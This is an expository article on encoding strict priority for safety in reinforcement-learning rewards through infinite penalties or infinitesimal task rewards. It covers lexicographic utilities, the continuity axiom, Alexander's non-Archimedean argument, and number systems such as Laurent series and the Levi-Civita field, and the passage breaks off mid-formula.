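# Infinite and infinitesimal rewards for giving safety strict priority

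## Safety penalties, task rewards and strict priority

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total of a numerical signal called the reward. Designers usually want the agent to be both useful and safe, so they commonly use a weighted sum that adds reward for the task and subtracts a penalty for harm. The penalty weight λ is a finite number that sets how much task reward one harm cancels. Because λ is finite, a risky action scores higher than a safe one if its task reward is large enough or its probability of harm is small enough. One proposal for removing this trade-off keeps the weighted sum but makes the penalty infinite or the task reward infinitesimal, using a number system in which such quantities still obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

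The single sum is based on Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). Strict priority for safety is an awkward case for this hypothesis. The goal is easy to state (do the task as well as possible without giving up any safety), but no fixed λ expresses it in every situation.

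### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the model assumes these probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

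A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected return from starting there and following the policy. The agent seeks a policy whose values are as high as possible.

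Comparing policies one by one is hopeless in all but tiny problems, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. The Bellman equation gets round this by tying the best achievable value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The quantity in square brackets, usually written Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. For a finite MDP with γ below 1, a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it always picks an action with the highest Q. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) calls this result the fundamental theorem of MDPs.

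The unknown V appears on both sides of the equation, but we can solve for it with value iteration or policy iteration. Value iteration starts from a guess, often zero everywhere, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. For a machine with a single state that receives a reward of 1 per step forever, with γ = 0.9, the equation is V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. Starting from zero, value iteration produces 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. Each pass reduces the error by a tenth, leaving about 0.05 after fifty passes. Policy iteration evaluates one policy exactly by solving a system of linear equations, which in this example is a single equation that gives 10 directly. It then switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats both steps until no switch improves the policy.

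Nothing in either procedure mentions the real numbers. They need rewards that one can add, multiply by probabilities and discount factors, and compare.

### Four routes

Suppose a delivery robot must choose one of four routes. Each trip is a single action that ends the run, so discounting has no effect. The last two columns show each route's score for two values of λ, where the score is the task reward minus λ times the risk of injury.

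| Route | Task reward | Risk of injury | Score at λ = 100 | Score at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1% | 9 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 50% | −40 | −490 |
| C | 4 | none | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |

Someone who gives safety strict priority ranks the routes C, D, A, B. The two riskless routes come first, ordered by task reward, followed by the risky ones in order of increasing risk. At λ = 100, however, the robot takes route A. Route A scores 10 − 0.01λ, which exceeds C's 4 until λ reaches 600 and D's 1 until λ reaches 900. If the risk on A were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, these thresholds would be 6 million and 9 million. Each finite λ therefore sets a break-even risk for any given gain in task reward. With λ = 600, the robot treats 6 extra units of task reward as exactly offsetting a 1% chance of hurting someone, whether or not the designer considered that trade-off.

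Designers mostly set the size of a safety penalty by hand. For autonomous driving, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic safety term as a manually set negative collision penalty, though some designers scale it with the damage or the car's speed at impact. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) used nine published reward functions to compare a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking place. Under seven of the nine, the crash earned more. The other two ranked staying parked above a certain crash, but still favored driving at very high crash risks. Even under the stricter of the two, driving would be preferred to staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

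One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. More importantly, these penalties were too small, and larger ones would have ranked a crash below staying parked. But *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* acknowledges that larger penalties have a drawback during training. An agent that still drives badly learns, correctly, that it is better off not driving, and then it may never improve. The paper suggests starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving gets better.

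### Why minus infinity fails

The obvious way to avoid choosing λ is to give an injury a reward of minus infinity. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) describe a cancer-treatment problem that seems to call for this, because the patient's death should be avoided no matter what. But they note that an infinitely negative reward breaks the classic algorithms, so designers resort to arbitrary finite values.

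The extended real numbers are the reals plus ∞ and −∞. Any positive number times −∞ is −∞, and adding a finite number to −∞ leaves it unchanged. If the penalty for injury is −∞, route A therefore scores 10 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞, and route B scores 10 + 0.5 × (−∞) = −∞. C and D keep their scores of 4 and 1 if we adopt the convention that zero times infinity is zero. So the robot avoids risking injury when it can. But if snow closes C and D, A and B tie, and the robot has no reason to prefer a 1% chance of hurting someone to a 50% chance.

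The same problem arises in decision theory. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio consider three coin tosses that all bring infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first brings nothing, the second a gain of 10,000 and the third a loss of 10,000. The second is the best and the third the worst, yet all three have an expected utility of ∞. If tails brings an infinite loss instead, the expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined even when the coin favours heads nine to one. An older example is Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. As *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* reports, Jeffrey, Duff and Hájek observed that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has the same infinite expectation as wagering outright.

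How much the tie between A and B matters depends on what the ranking is for. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) treats priority as a requirement and finds that enforcing it only requires forbidden values to be lower than the best permitted value. Minus infinity meets that condition as long as some action carries no risk, but in an MDP with long runs there is often no such action. If every policy carries even a remote chance of injury from every state, the Bellman equation can assign −∞ everywhere, so taking the maximum no longer distinguishes between actions. Learning rules that adjust an estimate by the difference between its old and new values also fail, because that difference is −∞ − (−∞), which is undefined.

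### An infinite penalty that obeys arithmetic

If a safety violation has a reward of −∞, every policy with a nonzero risk of violation has an expected reward of −∞, regardless of how large the risk is or how much finite task reward the policy earns. The solution is to use an infinite penalty that preserves differences in both risk and task reward.

An ordered field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and an order compatible with these operations. The real numbers are an ordered field with the Archimedean property, which means that any positive quantity, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other. Enough units of task reward therefore outweigh any finite penalty λ. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) discusses the cancer example and argues that this problem would disappear if rewards came from a suitable number system that lacks the Archimedean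 property and contains negative infinities. Ordered fields with infinite and infinitesimal numbers are called non-Archimedean, and mathematicians have several ways of constructing them.

Let ε be a fixed positive infinitesimal, which means that it is greater than zero and smaller than every positive real number. Its reciprocal, ω = 1/ε, is then larger than every real number. Charge the robot ω for each injury:

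- A scores 10 − 0.01ω
- B scores 10 − 0.5ω
- C scores 4
- D scores 1

D exceeds A by 1 − (10 − 0.01ω) = 0.01 × (ω − 900). This is positive because ω is greater than 900, the threshold that λ had to pass earlier, just as it is greater than 6 million, 9 million and every other real threshold. A exceeds B by 0.49ω, since their task rewards cancel. The ranking is therefore C, D, A, B, as strict priority requires. Chen and Rubio's coin tosses also have different values, since 0.5ω + 5,000 exceeds 0.5ω, which exceeds 0.5ω − 5,000, and ω − ω is 0.

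A finite weight of 901 would have ranked these four routes in the same order. But how large a finite weight must be depends on the particular MDP, whereas ω can be used without knowing the routes beforehand.

### Levels and lexicographic order

To compare two scores of the form a − bω, one compares the multiples of ω first, and the finite parts only if those multiples are equal. So one can drop ω and write each route as a pair with safety first, which makes A (−0.01, 10), B (−0.5, 10), C (0, 4) and D (0, 1). Lexicographic order compares such pairs by the first entry in which they differ, as a dictionary compares words, and it gives the same ranking of C, D, A, B. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses this order to define the goal for learning agents as a policy that maximises the first expected return and, among all policies that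 do so, also maximises the second.

Each rank in the order of priority is called a level, and here the safety level is above the task level. Two positive quantities share a level when a finite multiple of each exceeds the other. So 4 and 10 share a level, as do 0.01ω and 0.5ω, but 10 and 0.01ω do not, because no finite multiple of 10 reaches 0.01ω. More levels can be added. If the robot should also save energy, but only when choosing between routes that are equally safe and have the same task reward, each unit of energy it uses can carry a penalty of ε.

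Shakerinava and colleagues use a small four-step planning problem to show how strict priority for safety works over time. Leaving certain states carries a 0.1 probability of an unsafe outcome. From one starting state, the optimal policy goes left because that way is safer, even though it gives up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the policy goes right and collects the reward.

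They also compare three ways of finding a short path to a target when an unsafe region lies in the way: a penalty, a constraint on risk and the lexicographic approach. The penalty produces a path through the region, and so does the constraint if the permitted risk is above zero. The lexicographic path goes round the region. On the delivery routes, the robot takes A under a 1% cap on the risk of injury and C under a cap of zero. If C and D are closed, a cap of zero leaves the robot no permitted route, but under the lexicographic order it still chooses A over B.

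But the order is severe enough to send the robot down D, for a reward of 1, to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk on A. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves say that lexicographic objectives suit only settings where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such settings may be less common in practice.

### Infinite penalties and infinitesimal rewards

Doubling every reward in an MDP changes no decision. For real-valued rewards, Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences which satisfy their axioms fix the reward function only up to a positive scale factor. An ordered field allows the same rescaling by an infinitesimal factor, because x > y implies εx > εy whenever ε is positive. Multiply the scores of the four routes by ε, and remember that εω = 1:

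- A scores 10ε − 0.01
- B scores 10ε − 0.5
- C scores 4ε
- D scores ε

An injury now has a finite penalty of 1, and the task rewards are infinitesimal. The ranking is still C, D, A, B. Rescaling also works in a real MDP with many steps, because multiplying both sides of the Bellman equation by ε multiplies every value by ε and doesn't change the best action in any state. An infinite penalty with finite task rewards is therefore the same proposal as a finite penalty with infinitesimal task rewards, in different units. The second version is often easier to read, because the finite part of each score here is minus the probability of injury.

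For safety to have strict priority, the infinitesimal must multiply the task reward. Suppose a designer instead keeps the task rewards finite and sets the injury penalty to ε. Route A then scores 10 − 0.01ε, B scores 10 − 0.5ε, and C and D still score 4 and 1, so the order becomes A, B, C, D. Safety decides only between A and B, whose task rewards are equal. If B's task reward were 4.001 instead of 10, the robot would still choose B over C, accepting a 50% chance of injuring someone for an extra 0.001 of reward.

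## Which preferences cannot be captured by real-valued rewards

A finite penalty weight of 901 ranks the four delivery routes the same way an infinite penalty does, so that example alone doesn't show that infinite numbers are necessary. Whether real numbers are enough depends on which preferences the designer wants the reward to express. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that real numbers can represent preferences over risky options if and only if those preferences meet four conditions. Strict priority for safety fails one of them.

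### The continuity axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is about lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 99% chance of a safe trip and a 1% chance of an injury. If p and r are lotteries, then αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. The theory has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
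- Transitivity: an agent that likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, likes p at least as much as r.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse, where both mixtures give p and r positive probability.

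Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when we can give each outcome a real number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

The delivery robot prefers a safe trip with a task reward of 4 to a safe trip with a task reward of 1, and it prefers either to an injury. Continuity requires that, if the risk of injury is small enough, the robot choose a gamble between the reward of 4 and an injury over a certain reward of 1. A robot that gives safety strict priority rejects that gamble however small the risk is.

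If utilities are real numbers, the robot will always accept a small enough risk of injury, as it does with finite penalty weights. Suppose an injury has utility −L and a trip has utility 4 without an injury. If the probability of injury is x, the trip's expected utility is 4(1 − x) − Lx, which exceeds 1 whenever x is below 3/(4 + L). This bound is positive for every L.

Strict priority satisfies the other three axioms, of which independence is the least obvious. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the difference between their risks of injury by a constant factor, so the safer lottery stays safer. If their risks are equal, they stay equal, and the same reasoning applies to the lotteries' task rewards.

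This section is about which preferences a designer can express, and a designer may well want to rule out trading any safety for other benefits. People make such trades themselves when they drive across town to save a little money and accept a small risk of death. This is a fair reason to doubt that anyone really gives safety strict priority, and perhaps to doubt that we should want a robot to.

### Hausner's theorem and the number of levels

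Hausner showed in 1954 that if we drop continuity and keep the other three axioms, the agent still maximises expected utility. The utility is now a vector with one entry for each level, and the agent compares these vectors lexicographically.

Shakerinava and colleagues describe Hausner's vectors as having arbitrary dimension, but n − 1 levels are always enough for n outcomes. The n probabilities in a lottery sum to 1, so only n − 1 of them can vary freely. Each new level has to separate some lotteries that all the higher levels leave tied, which uses up one of these n − 1 degrees of freedom. The robot's three outcomes above therefore need at most two levels, and because continuity fails, they need exactly two.

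With infinitely many outcomes, a reward vector of any finite length may be too short. An example is an endless list of harms in which any difference in the probability of the first harm outweighs all the others, any difference in the second outweighs everything after it, and so on. If two lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes differ in the probability of any harm, the first harm on which they differ decides between them. This ordering satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but each harm needs its own entry in the vector, so five entries are too few for even the first six harms.

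So if there are infinitely many outcomes, using a finite-dimensional vector is an additional assumption. Fishburn and LaValle (1998) use finite-dimensional vectors when they combine Hausner's theory with a theory of subjective probability.

### One unsafe outcome

Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which exactly two levels are necessary and sufficient. They single out one unsafe outcome, such as an injury, and call all the others safe. Their Safety First axiom requires the agent to prefer any safe lottery to any lottery with a positive probability of the unsafe outcome. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries, and continuity for lotteries over safe outcomes only. They also assume that the agent prefers some safe outcomes to others.

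Safety First compares safe lotteries with risky ones, but together with independence it also determines the choice between two risky ones. Suppose one lottery has a 1% risk of injury and another has a 50% risk. Independence lets us remove the 1% chance of injury they share. The rest of the first lottery is safe, while the rest of the second has an injury probability of 49/99, so the agent prefers the first by Safety First. When both risks are equal, the same step removes injury from both lotteries, and the agent compares what they offer if no injury occurs.

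Shakerinava and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy these assumptions exactly when a utility of the following form represents them:

- (0, u′(o)) for a safe outcome o, where u′ is an ordinary real-valued utility
- (−1, 0) for the unsafe outcome

The first entry of a lottery's expected utility is then the probability of safety minus 1. The second is the expected utility from the task, with the unsafe outcome counted as zero. Suppose a lottery has a 1/3 chance of injury, a 1/2 chance of a safe trip worth 4 and a 1/6 chance of a safe trip worth 1. Its expected utility is (−1/3, 13/6). The second entry, 13/6, is the 2/3 probability of safety times 3.25, the expected reward given a safe trip. Either 13/6 or 3.25 could be used as the second entry, because the agent compares second entries only when two lotteries have the same probability of safety.

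The numbers in these vectors are less fixed than ordinary utilities. One can change the unit and zero point of each level, and also add any multiple of the first entry to the second. The unsafe outcome could be (−1, 500) or (−1, −500) instead of (−1, 0) without changing any preferences. The second entry only matters when two lotteries have equal risks, and then the change adds the same amount to both.

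Neither real-valued nor infinite rewards can express a cap on risk. Shakerinava and colleagues note that constrained problems violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose the robot may accept a risk of up to 1%. It then prefers a trip with a 1% risk and a reward of 10 to a safe trip with a reward of 4. Now mix each of these half and half with a third trip that has a 1.5% risk. The first mixture has a risk of 1.25%, which exceeds the cap, and the second has a risk of 0.75%, which doesn't, so the preference reverses. Expected values in an ordered field can't produce this reversal, because mixing both lotteries with a third multiplies the difference between their expected values by a positive number, which leaves its sign unchanged. Of the four axioms, continuity is therefore the only one whose failure infinite values can accommodate.

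### Rewards along a run

So far the agent has made a single choice, but in an MDP it receives rewards step by step. We need a reason why the utility of a whole run should break down into rewards for its steps. Shakerinava and colleagues describe a run as a sequence of events, where an event is whatever happens in one step. They write e·τ for the event e followed by the sequence τ.

Their additional axiom is Memorylessness. If we place the same event in front of two lotteries over continuations, either the agent's preference between them stays the same, or the event makes the agent indifferent between all continuations, as it does when it ends the run. Any preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and Memorylessness then have a vector utility with

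u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

Here r(e) is a vector of rewards, one for each level, and Γ(e) is a matrix that replaces the discount factor. The empty sequence has zero utility.

The equation holds because two utilities that represent the same preferences can differ only in the unit and zero point of each level and in multiples of higher levels added to lower ones. If e leaves preferences over continuations unchanged, then u(e·τ), as a function of τ, represents the same preferences as u(τ). The two therefore differ only in these ways, and a matrix Γ(e) and a vector r(e) describe the difference. If e ends the run, Γ(e) is the zero matrix.

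For the case with one unsafe outcome, the matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (r(e), γ(e)), where r(e) is now the task reward of a safe event and γ(e) is a positive multiplier. Written out level by level, the equation for an event that doesn't end the run is

- Safety: u₁(e·τ) = u₁(τ)
- Task: u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)

The safety level passes back unchanged, without any discount. The factor 1 + u₁(τ) in the second line is the probability that the rest of the run is safe.

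Say the robot first earns 3, and then has a 10% chance of injuring someone and a 90% chance of earning 5, with γ(e) = 1. The continuation has a utility of (−0.1, 4.5), so the whole run has a utility of (−0.1, 0.9 × 3 + 4.5), or (−0.1, 7.2). Adding up expected task rewards would give 7.5, which is 0.3 higher because it includes the reward of 3 that the robot forfeits in the 10% of runs that end in injury. With only one unsafe outcome, all runs that end in injury are equally bad, whatever the robot achieved beforehand. A designer who wants to count the deliveries made before an accident has to distinguish between several unsafe outcomes.

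Bowling and colleagues obtain the scalar version of this equation by requiring all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, Temporal γ-Indifference. The fifth axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between a mixture that gives e·A with probability 1/(1 + γ) and B with probability γ/(1 + γ), and the same mixture with A and B exchanged. If u(e·A) = r(e) + γu(A), both mixtures have an expected utility of (r(e) + γu(A) + γu(B))/(1 + γ), so any agent that maximises discounted reward satisfies the axiom. Conversely, the five axioms together guarantee that a real-valued reward exists.

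Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom is also more restrictive than Memorylessness, which allows a different multiplier for each event, including multipliers above 1. Shakerinava and colleagues can get a single discount factor at the task level by adding Temporal γ-Indifference for safe outcomes alone. The essential difference between the two sets of axioms is therefore whether continuity also covers the unsafe outcome.

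The vector equation above requires a finite number of levels, but even a machine with a single event can need infinitely many. Suppose the machine can repeat the event any number of times before it stops, and its owner values each additional repetition infinitely more than all the earlier ones together. Given two lotteries over run lengths, the owner finds the longest run whose probability differs between them and prefers the lottery that makes that run more likely. Adding one repetition to the front of every run doesn't affect such comparisons, so Memorylessness holds. But each new run length needs a new level, so no finite matrix is large enough. An infinite multiplier ω can represent these preferences. If u(e·τ) = 1 + ωu(τ), runs of one, two and three events have utilities of 1, 1 + ω and 1 + ω + ω².

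### Alexander's argument from endless sequences

Alexander's argument that real-valued rewards are too narrow does not use probabilities. He starts with a collection of things, some of which are "significantly less" than others, written x ≪ y. Such an ordering is Archimedean if every infinite sequence of significant increases eventually passes any given element: for every sequence x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … and every y, there is some xᵢ with y ≪ xᵢ. A real-valued function f measures the ordering accurately if, for some fixed r > 0, x ≪ y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y) − r.

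He then proves that no real-valued function accurately measures an ordering that isn't Archimedean. Suppose that some f did, and take an infinite sequence x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … that never significantly exceeds y. Each step raises f by at least r, so n steps raise it by at least nr. For a large enough n, f(xₙ) is greater than f(y) + r. But then y ≪ xₙ, which contradicts the assumption that the sequence never significantly exceeds y.

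Alexander applies this to a robotic surgeon treating cancer. Suppose there are infinitely many bad procedures, each significantly worse than the last, but all significantly better than killing the patient. If each penalty must be at least r larger than the one before, the penalties eventually exceed any finite penalty for killing the patient.

The proof is correct, but it depends on the fixed gap. Without that gap, the procedures could have penalties of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with a penalty of 2 for death. These numbers preserve the correct order, and a surgeon who knows what each action will lead to needs only that order to choose the best one. Alexander observes that real-valued measurements that respect the order must bunch together in this way. Real-valued rewards can still express the correct choice, but the bunching would make learning hard when rewards are noisy, because small errors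 would hide the differences between procedures far down the list.

The result also requires an infinite list of procedures. For a thousand procedures, penalties of 1 to 1,000 and a penalty of 1,001 for death represent the ordering correctly. But they don't give the patient's life strict priority, because the surgeon would accept a risk of death of almost 50% to avoid procedure number 500. The failure of continuity is more relevant to safety, since it needs only three outcomes and arises as soon as probabilities are involved.

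One could dispute that medical procedures form an endless list of this kind, so Alexander also gives a mathematical example. An agent types out theories of arithmetic and earns applause according to their logical strength. The first is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Each later theory adds the statement that the previous one is consistent, which makes it significantly stronger. Another theory, Peano arithmetic plus the statement that all of these theories together are consistent, is significantly stronger than every theory in the sequence. This ordering is provably non-Archimedean, so real-valued rewards cannot represent it accurately.

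### Can a large finite reward do the same work?

Alexander argues that a reward of a million cannot always replace an infinite one, even though an agent will learn to prefer either to a reward of 0.1. In Alexander's example, a red button gives a reward of 1 at every press. A blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th presses, and so on through the powers of two, and nothing on the presses in between. An agent that values the infinite reward correctly always keeps pressing blue.

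If we replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the agent eventually does better by switching to red. After blue press number 1,048,576, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and pressing red that many times would earn 1,048,576. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent switches much earlier, after the 1,024th blue press. The next blue reward is then worth only about 34 after discounting, whereas pressing red in the meantime is worth almost 100.

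But the finite prize fails only because the waits grow without limit. If the designer knows that the run lasts ten million presses, a prize of 10,000,001 is enough, since one such prize exceeds the total reward available from the red button. A finite penalty weight is also enough in any known finite MDP with a discount factor below 1. There are finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, and each pair of them has a finite threshold, like the 600 and 900 of the delivery routes. A weight above the largest threshold ranks these policies as strict priority does. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

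Alexander considers a version of this reply in which the prize grows with the waits, so that blue press number 2ʲ pays 1,000,000 × 2ʲ. He objects that this merely builds the correct actions into the reward, and that it works only because two buttons are simple enough to understand completely. He expects such tuning to become intractable in environments complicated enough to need a capable agent. This is a good practical argument for infinite rewards where the designer doesn't know the environment or how long the agent will run in it. But in making it, he concedes that suitable real-valued rewards exist even for the two buttons.

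He argues that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), because an AGI should at least be able to understand and attempt tasks with non-Archimedean rewards, and traditional reinforcement learning can't express these rewards. The theorem supports only the second premise, and only if expressing a reward means measuring it with a fixed gap.

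Alexander's argument also relies on the unproved assumption that a system can attempt a task only if its training signal accurately measures success at that task. But a logician on a fixed salary can try to write down the strongest theory she can think of. Likewise, an agent might learn to reason about infinite orderings because this earns it ordinary finite rewards elsewhere. Any actual agent also types only finitely many theories in its lifetime, and real numbers can measure a finite list of theories.

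Alexander proposes two remedies. One is to tell the agent which behaviour is preferable instead of giving it numbers, though the same problem returns if a learner then fits a real-valued utility to these preferences. The other is to take rewards from a number system larger than the reals, and he compares several candidates.

### Utilities in a non-Archimedean field

Hausner's theorem gives utilities that are vectors. Obtaining single utilities in a non-Archimedean field requires replacing the standard continuity axiom with a weaker one and allowing lotteries with infinitesimal probabilities.

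Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, allows probabilities to be any elements between 0 and 1 of an ordered field F that contains the real numbers and some infinitesimals. His non-Archimedean continuity axiom requires that, if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then for some α in F strictly between 0 and 1, it is indifferent between q and αp + (1 − α)r. Together with completeness, transitivity and independence for these richer lotteries, this axiom gives an expected utility with values in F, unique up to the choice of unit and zero point.

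The robot that refused every real risk satisfies the new axiom. Let an injury have a utility of −ω, and let x be the probability of injury at which the robot is indifferent between a certain 1 and a likely 4. Then 4(1 − x) − ωx = 1, so x = 3/(4 + ω). This is the formula we found for a finite penalty L, with ω replacing L. Since x is positive but smaller than every positive real number, the robot still refuses every real risk.

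Hammond used infinitesimal probabilities for a different purpose. In game theory, a player sometimes has to consider what to believe after an opponent makes a move that had a probability of zero. The usual rule for updating beliefs then requires dividing by zero, and infinitesimal probabilities avoid this. Hammond sees no good reason to give up classical utility theory where the probabilities are known and real, so his main theorem restores the standard continuity axiom for such lotteries. In that theorem, only probabilities can be infinitesimal and utilities are real, which rules out an infinite penalty. The support for infinite penalties comes from his intermediate result, which doesn't include the continuity axiom.

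*Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg, 2011) is mainly about infinite utilities. McClennen objected that Pascal's Wager tells us to maximise expected utility, although the theorem that justifies doing so excludes infinite utilities. Herzberg replies with a version of the theorem for the hyperreal numbers, a non-Archimedean field that obeys many of the same laws as the reals. His Infinitesimal Continuity axiom is the standard continuity axiom with hyperreal probabilities allowed in the mixtures. If the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r must be better than q and another worse, but the weight on p or r may be infinitesimal. For finitely many basic outcomes, this axiom and the other three guarantee hyperreal utilities if the preferences are also definable in a technical sense.

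The new continuity axiom is weaker than the old one, but Herzberg notes that independence becomes stronger because it must also hold for hyperreal probabilities. The agent must also have complete preferences over lotteries with infinitesimal probabilities. No finite record of observed frequencies could distinguish these lotteries from ones without infinitesimal probabilities.

These extra preferences determine how large the infinite penalty is. Hájek objected that any particular infinite number would be an arbitrary choice for the value of salvation. Herzberg answers that all utilities depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. But changing the unit to turn a penalty of ω into ω² would also multiply the task rewards by ω. If the task rewards stay at 4 and 1, the two penalties express different preferences. At an injury risk of 1/ω, the robot prefers the likely 4 to the certain 1 under a penalty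 of ω, but refuses it under ω². For lotteries with real probabilities, both penalties produce the same ranking.

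## Number systems with infinite and infinitesimal values

So far ε and ω have been symbols that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Whether numbers like √ε or ω^ω also exist depends on the number system. Five systems matter here, each containing a copy of the one before it: the rational functions of ε, the formal Laurent series, the Levi-Civita field, the hyperreal numbers and the surreal numbers. The numbers in the richer systems are harder to store on a computer and to compare.

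The delivery robot is indifferent between a certain reward of 1 and a likely reward of 4 when the risk equals the break-even value of 3/(4 + ω).

### Rational functions of ε

A rational function of ε is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are polynomials in ε. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of 3/(4 + ω) by ε gives 3ε/(1 + 4ε), which has this form. Hammond wanted the range of allowed probabilities to be as small as possible, and the rational functions of ε are the smallest field that contains both the real numbers and ε.

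To find the sign of a rational function, one first rescales it so that the lowest power of ε in the denominator is 1, with coefficient 1. The sign is then that of the coefficient of the lowest power in the numerator. To compare two elements, one subtracts them:

3ε − 3ε/(1 + 4ε) = 12ε²/(1 + 4ε)

The result is positive, so the break-even risk is slightly less than 3ε. We can also describe this order by saying that a rational function is positive exactly when replacing ε with any small enough positive real number gives a positive value.

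If the coefficients are rational numbers, a computer can store such a fraction as two finite lists and do all these calculations exactly. (No computer can store arbitrary real coefficients, but that is equally true of ordinary real-valued rewards.)

### Formal Laurent series

Long division turns the break-even risk into an infinite series:

3ε/(1 + 4ε) = 3ε − 12ε² + 48ε³ − 192ε⁴ + …

Multiplying the series by 1 + 4ε confirms this, because everything except 3ε cancels. A formal Laurent series is any series of this kind with whole-number exponents and a lowest exponent, which may be negative. 5ω² − 3 + ε is also a Laurent series, since ω² is ε⁻². The coefficients can grow at any rate, because we never substitute a real number for ε and add up the terms.

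The larger of two series is the one with the larger coefficient at the lowest power where their coefficients differ. In an example from Alexander, 999999ε⁵ is less than 0.00001ε⁴ because their coefficients of ε⁴ are 0 and 0.00001.

Some Laurent series are not rational functions. Hammond's example is 1 + ε + ε⁴ + ε⁹ + …, where the exponents are the square numbers. Hammond compares it to the decimal expansion of √2, which never repeats and so has no limit among the fractions. The Laurent series fill these gaps in the rational functions, much as the real numbers fill those between fractions.

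A computer can store a Laurent series only by cutting it off after finitely many terms or by keeping a program that produces the coefficients one after another. Comparing the coefficients of two series in order will eventually show which is larger if they differ, but will never finish if they are equal, and no general method can detect that they are equal. Suppose the coefficient of εᵏ is 1 if a given program halts at its kth step and 0 otherwise. A general method for deciding whether such a series is greater than zero would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

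Laurent series also lack some roots. An ordered field is real closed if every positive element has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root, as is the case for the real numbers. But ε has no square root among the Laurent series. Squaring a series doubles its lowest exponent, so a square always has an even lowest exponent, whereas that of ε is 1. For a similar reason, x³ = ε has no solution. The rational functions lack these roots too, and even √(1 + ε), which is the Laurent series 1 + ε/2 − ε²/8 + …

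The missing roots could matter when probabilities are infinitesimal. A reward that is 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise has variance ε − ε². Its standard deviation, √(ε − ε²), is not a Laurent series.

### The Levi-Civita field

Tullio Levi-Civita introduced a larger field in the 1890s. Its elements are series in ε with rational exponents, only finitely many of which lie below any given bound. Mathematicians call such a set of exponents left-finite. The exponents of ε^(1/2) + ε^(3/2) + ε^(5/2) + … are left-finite, but those of ε^(1/2) + ε^(2/3) + ε^(3/4) + … aren't, because infinitely many of them are less than 1. *On the topological structure of the Hahn field and convergence* (2019) studies a still larger field, which includes the second series because it only requires every nonempty set of exponents taken from a series to have a smallest member.

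Comparison works as it does for Laurent series. To multiply two elements, one adds exponents, so (1 + ε^(1/2))(1 − ε^(1/2)) = 1 − ε. The break-even risk now has a square root:

√(3ε/(1 + 4ε)) = √3 × (ε^(1/2) − 2ε^(3/2) + 6ε^(5/2) − …)

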